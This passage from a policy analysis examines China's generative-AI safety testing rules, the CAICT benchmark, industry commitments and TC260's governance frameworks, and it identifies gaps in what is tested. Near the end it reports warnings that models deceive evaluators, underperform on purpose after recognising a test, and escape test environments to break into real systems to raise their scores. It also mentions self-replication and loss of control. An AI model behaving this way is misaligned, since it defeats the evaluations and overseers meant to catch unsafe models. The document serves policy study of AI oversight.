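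TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, personal rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The developer builds three question banks and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
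|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The developer runs the first test three times, judging the results once with people, once with a keyword list and once with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). Each run must score at least 90%. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. The developer should update it every week and the question banks every month.

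The third test, like CAICT's Responsibility Score, penalises needless refusals. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to give acceptable answers on some politically sensitive topics instead of avoiding them.

Training data must also meet pass marks. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96% of those items must be free of the 31 risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and 98% of that sample must pass.

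A model can pass these tests despite serious gaps in its safety. The bank of questions it should refuse needs only 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 500 had 20 questions on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96% and pass. The failure would not be visible in the developer's overall score, though the regulator might notice it in its own checks.

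Developers also have considerable control over the assessment. They write the questions and may do the testing themselves, as long as the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality sign the report. They may also report only partial compliance if they explain why. TC260 does not say how often the regulator accepts such reports.

A single clause covers the severe risks that CAICT later added to its benchmark. In it, providers are told to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, replicate itself, modify itself, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. The clause has no question bank or pass mark.

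### The current version

TC260-003 became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

The question bank sizes and pass marks are the same as before, but most are now in an appendix "for reference". The 90% pass mark for generated content is still in the main text. According to the appendix, the banks should also cover every medium and language the service offers, so a developer of an image generator can't test only its text.

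The requirements became more detailed about ordinary services, but the main text no longer contains the clause on long-term risks, which was their only direct reference to deception and self-replication.

Neither version requires developers to test a model with jailbreaks. The 2025 standard requires them to monitor inputs for injection and other attacks, but under its reference method an assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, without attacking the model. If CAICT used jailbreaks in its second round, it was testing something that a developer could leave out of its filing assessment.

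### Does a CAICT result count?

No known source says that a CAICT result counts towards filing. TC260-003, the main text of its successor and the CAC's latest notice do not mention the benchmark.

TC260-003 does not restrict which outside agency a developer may hire for the assessment, so CAICT could presumably do it. But the assessment must cover the 31 risks and include checks of the developer's training data and complaint procedures, which would take more than a benchmark score. At most, a developer might attach a CAICT benchmark result as supporting evidence, and it is unclear how much weight the CAC would give it.

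CAICT is not listed as a drafter of either version, which also suggests that its benchmark is not closely tied to the filing rules. Five of the eight developers in its first round (Alibaba, SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab, Baichuan and Zhipu) did help to draft TC260-003. The drafters of the 2025 version include the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, the institute behind the rival benchmark. Chen reports that the centre wants its platform to support industry compliance, so CAICT may face competition if regulators begin to rely on outside tests.

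One advantage CAICT has over the filing system is that it can test models released only for download, as it did with the coding models in 2025. Developers of such models might not have to file, since the legal duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China.

### Voluntary commitments

In December 2024, AIIA announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, had agreed to its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The commitments include taking suitable safety measures when releasing open-source models and doing research on frontier safety. Zhipu had already signed an international set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

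The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that in mid-2025 the association did not appear equipped to test models itself. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It left testing to members such as CAICT, and Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear.

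On 26 July 2025, at the association's session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, an extended version of the AIIA text. The framework has seven commitments. According to CAICT's account of the launch, the main additions are international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Companies promise to have specialists attack their models before each release or update, to disclose the models' limitations, and to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk areas.

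The framework sets no pass marks, deadlines or penalties. A company could honour the commitment to test and still release a model that did badly. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on verification through testing. It did not name the benchmark, but the benchmark could have a role in that work. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of AIIA commitments on agent safety, according to AI Safety in China.

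### CAICT and the standards committee in 2026

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and Wei Kai, the CAICT director who presented the benchmark's second-quarter focus in 2024, is one of four vice-chairs. Through Wei, CAICT now has a more direct way to influence official standards that developers may have to follow when they file a service.

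At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Mutual recognition would be hard with anonymous scores, because a foreign regulator would need to know which model had passed.

The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were closer to everyday concerns: risk grading, companies' security capabilities, human-like interactive services, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents could cover some loss-of-control risks, but the list has no separate item for deception or help with weapons.

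TC260's governance framework goes further. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its first version, in September 2024, warned that future AI might replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added preventing loss of control as a principle. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released the third on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance.

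TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these risks as problems that already exist. It warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, and cites reports of models that performed worse on purpose after recognising a test. It also describes models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores.

The framework is not binding. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview carried by the news site 杭州网, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it.

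Officials also acknowledge gaps in the compulsory tests. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined the intended remedy, a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li did not name any institution, but CAICT would be an obvious candidate for the third-party verification.

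### Two readings of the system

On an optimistic reading, China is building the capacity to test for serious risks and could make such tests compulsory later. CAICT has added frontier risks to its benchmark and is a member of the new working group. Concordia AI counted at least three government-backed institutes that had published frontier safety benchmarks or evaluations by the end of 2024. President Xi Jinping has also lent political support, saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

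The working group could also turn a test for deception into an official requirement, as happened with TC260-003, which went from technical document to published national standard in about 14 months.

The more sceptical reading, that China makes content control compulsory and leaves frontier-risk tests voluntary, better describes the rules in late 2026. A developer needs a 90% pass rate on a list of risks that begins with subversion of state power, but no known filing rule sets a pass mark for deception, self-replication or help with biological weapons. "Content control" is a slightly too narrow label because the list also covers privacy, discrimination and trade secrets, but none of these is a frontier risk.

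The loss of the long-term-risk clause also counts against the optimistic reading, because the filing requirements included this voluntary concern but it is not in the main text of the national standard. TC260 may have thought it fit better in the governance framework, but developers now find these risks addressed mainly in a document they have no legal duty to follow.

New rules could still change this. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents, in which they told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. In July the state planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law. Two groups of legal scholars want such a law to cover extreme risks, but neither proposal is government policy.

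Until such a rule exists, CAICT can test a model for frontier risks only if it can download the model or the developer submits it. A company that expected a poor result on deception could keep its model out of the test and still complete its filing.
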